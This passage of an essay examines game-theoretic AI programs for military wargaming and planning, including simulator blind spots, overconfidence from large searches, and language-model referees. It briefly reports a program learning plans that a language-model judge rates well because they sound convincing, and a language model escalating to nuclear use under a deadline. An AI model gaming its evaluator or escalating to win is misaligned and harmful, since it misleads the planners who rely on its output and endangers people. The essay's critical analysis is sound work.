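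Military use is the best documented publicly. Sandholm founded the company Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt the technology for government use, including wargames. That August it received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *A Poker-Playing Robot Goes To Work for the Pentagon*. By late 2020, Carnegie Mellon University was saying that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence.

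The word "fields" implies that someone was using the products, but the university didn't name the users or give any results. Sandholm declined to discuss specific projects, though iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military* reports his view that the approach could handle simulated decisions such as where to place military units. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) points out that secrecy makes such systems hard to judge from outside, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that the products didn't work.

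There is less evidence that these methods help in business. Another of Sandholm's companies, Strategic Machine, offers similar methods for negotiation, pricing, finance, auctions, political campaigns and medical treatment planning, according to a speaker biography from Stanford University. The biography gives no examples of better results in any of these areas.

DeepMind (2022) presented DeepNash as a step towards AI that could operate in real situations where it has limited information about other people. Four years later, there seems to be no public record of anyone using it for anything except Stratego, though DeepMind may have reused parts of the method without announcing it.

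### The case for military use

A battle suits the method better than a negotiation does, because the two sides' aims are more directly opposed, both sides hide information, and armed forces already have detailed simulators. In May 2026, the Department of Defense invited companies to propose a system much like Ataraxos. *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* asks for a program that finds approximate Nash equilibria through self-play in realistic simulations and clearly outperforms expert human planners.

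Such a program is attractive because it looks for plans that hold up against the enemy's best reply. Human planners may focus on the reply they think most likely, and an enemy who realises this can do something else. The program could also try far more combinations of moves than human planners could in the time available.

Ataraxos could be useful as a practice opponent even if nobody trusted its advice. The US Marine Corps scheduled an online tournament called Mindgame for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, in which military personnel, government civilians and contractors play against a Strategy Robot program. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the simulations involve drone swarms and carrier strike groups. A practice opponent can be valuable by exploiting players' bad habits, without faithfully modeling any real enemy,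 and a mistake in practice can lose only a game.

### The danger of trusting the simulator

Using the program to choose real plans is riskier. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force, expects AI to plan for both sides in future wargames. But *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Niewood as saying that the fog of war, even on one's own side, "is not something we really know how to incorporate". Stratego has hidden information but very little fog of this kind, because players always know where their own pieces are and every piece goes where its player puts it.

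Suppose a simulator leaves out radio jamming, which the enemy can use. Plan A depends on close radio coordination, and plan B doesn't.

| | Chance of success without jamming | Chance of success with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70% | 40% |
| Plan B | 60% | 55% |

Suppose the program recommends plan A because its simulation leaves out jamming. The enemy would do better by jamming whichever plan it faces, which makes plan B the right choice. A million simulated battles would measure plan A's 70% success rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, which might make planners more confident in it, but would not reveal the jamming. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a game-theory planning tool whose developers mention jamming as one possible attack. Planners can add a threat like this once they think of it, but threats nobody has thought of are a harder problem.

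Searching through more plans can make the overconfidence worse. For example, a simulator might evaluate 100 plans that would each really succeed half the time. If its omissions typically shift each estimate by 10 percentage points up or down, independently of the others, the best-looking plan will appear to succeed about 75% of the time. The search will have picked the plan whose chances the simulator overestimates most. Self-play is especially prone to this because it compares a huge number of policies.

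### Could language models fill the gaps?

One response is to make wargames less rigid. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, warns that teaching games with strict rules can simplify a scenario until it is "detached from reality". The college has tried looser games in which language models help decide what happens. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame experiment, which also evaluated language models, in November 2025.

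Language models can respond to an action that the rules don't cover. But if a model also decides whether the action succeeds, the game no longer has the fixed rules and reliable score that Ataraxos's training needs. A program trained on such a game might learn to make plans that the model rates as successful because they sound convincing. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin's concerns include opaque rulings and games that escalate because of how the model describes events. These concerns don't apply directly to a program like Ataraxos, which produces moves and probabilities instead of text.

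Niewood suggests using AI to build "personas" of commanders, which might bring some of the fog of war into the simulation. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts this would be enough, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how weird people are. This objection applies less to a true equilibrium policy, whose guarantee also covers odd opponents, but only if the simulator includes everything they might do and the game is zero-sum.

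Wars are not zero-sum, since both sides can lose, most obviously in a nuclear exchange. A program rewarded only for winning a battle would ignore the risk of a wider war unless its score included that risk. Having a deadline also matters. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three language models, since superseded, play out nuclear crises. One seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The experiment tested language models, but a program trained by self-play would also have a reason to gamble late in a game it was about to lose.

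Somebody therefore has to decide how much capturing a bridge is worth compared with lowering the risk of escalation. A planner at US Forces Japan, writing in War on the Rocks, found that language models greatly reduced the time it took to draft and revise plans but couldn't settle which competing aim should come first. Ataraxos didn't have to rank competing aims, because the rules of Stratego make the Flag the objective.

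The Mindgame tournament could show that a game-theoretic program beats military personnel in a simulator. To find out whether its plans would work outside the simulator, the armed forces would have to test them in field exercises, where radios really fail and units get lost, and compare the results with the simulator's predictions.
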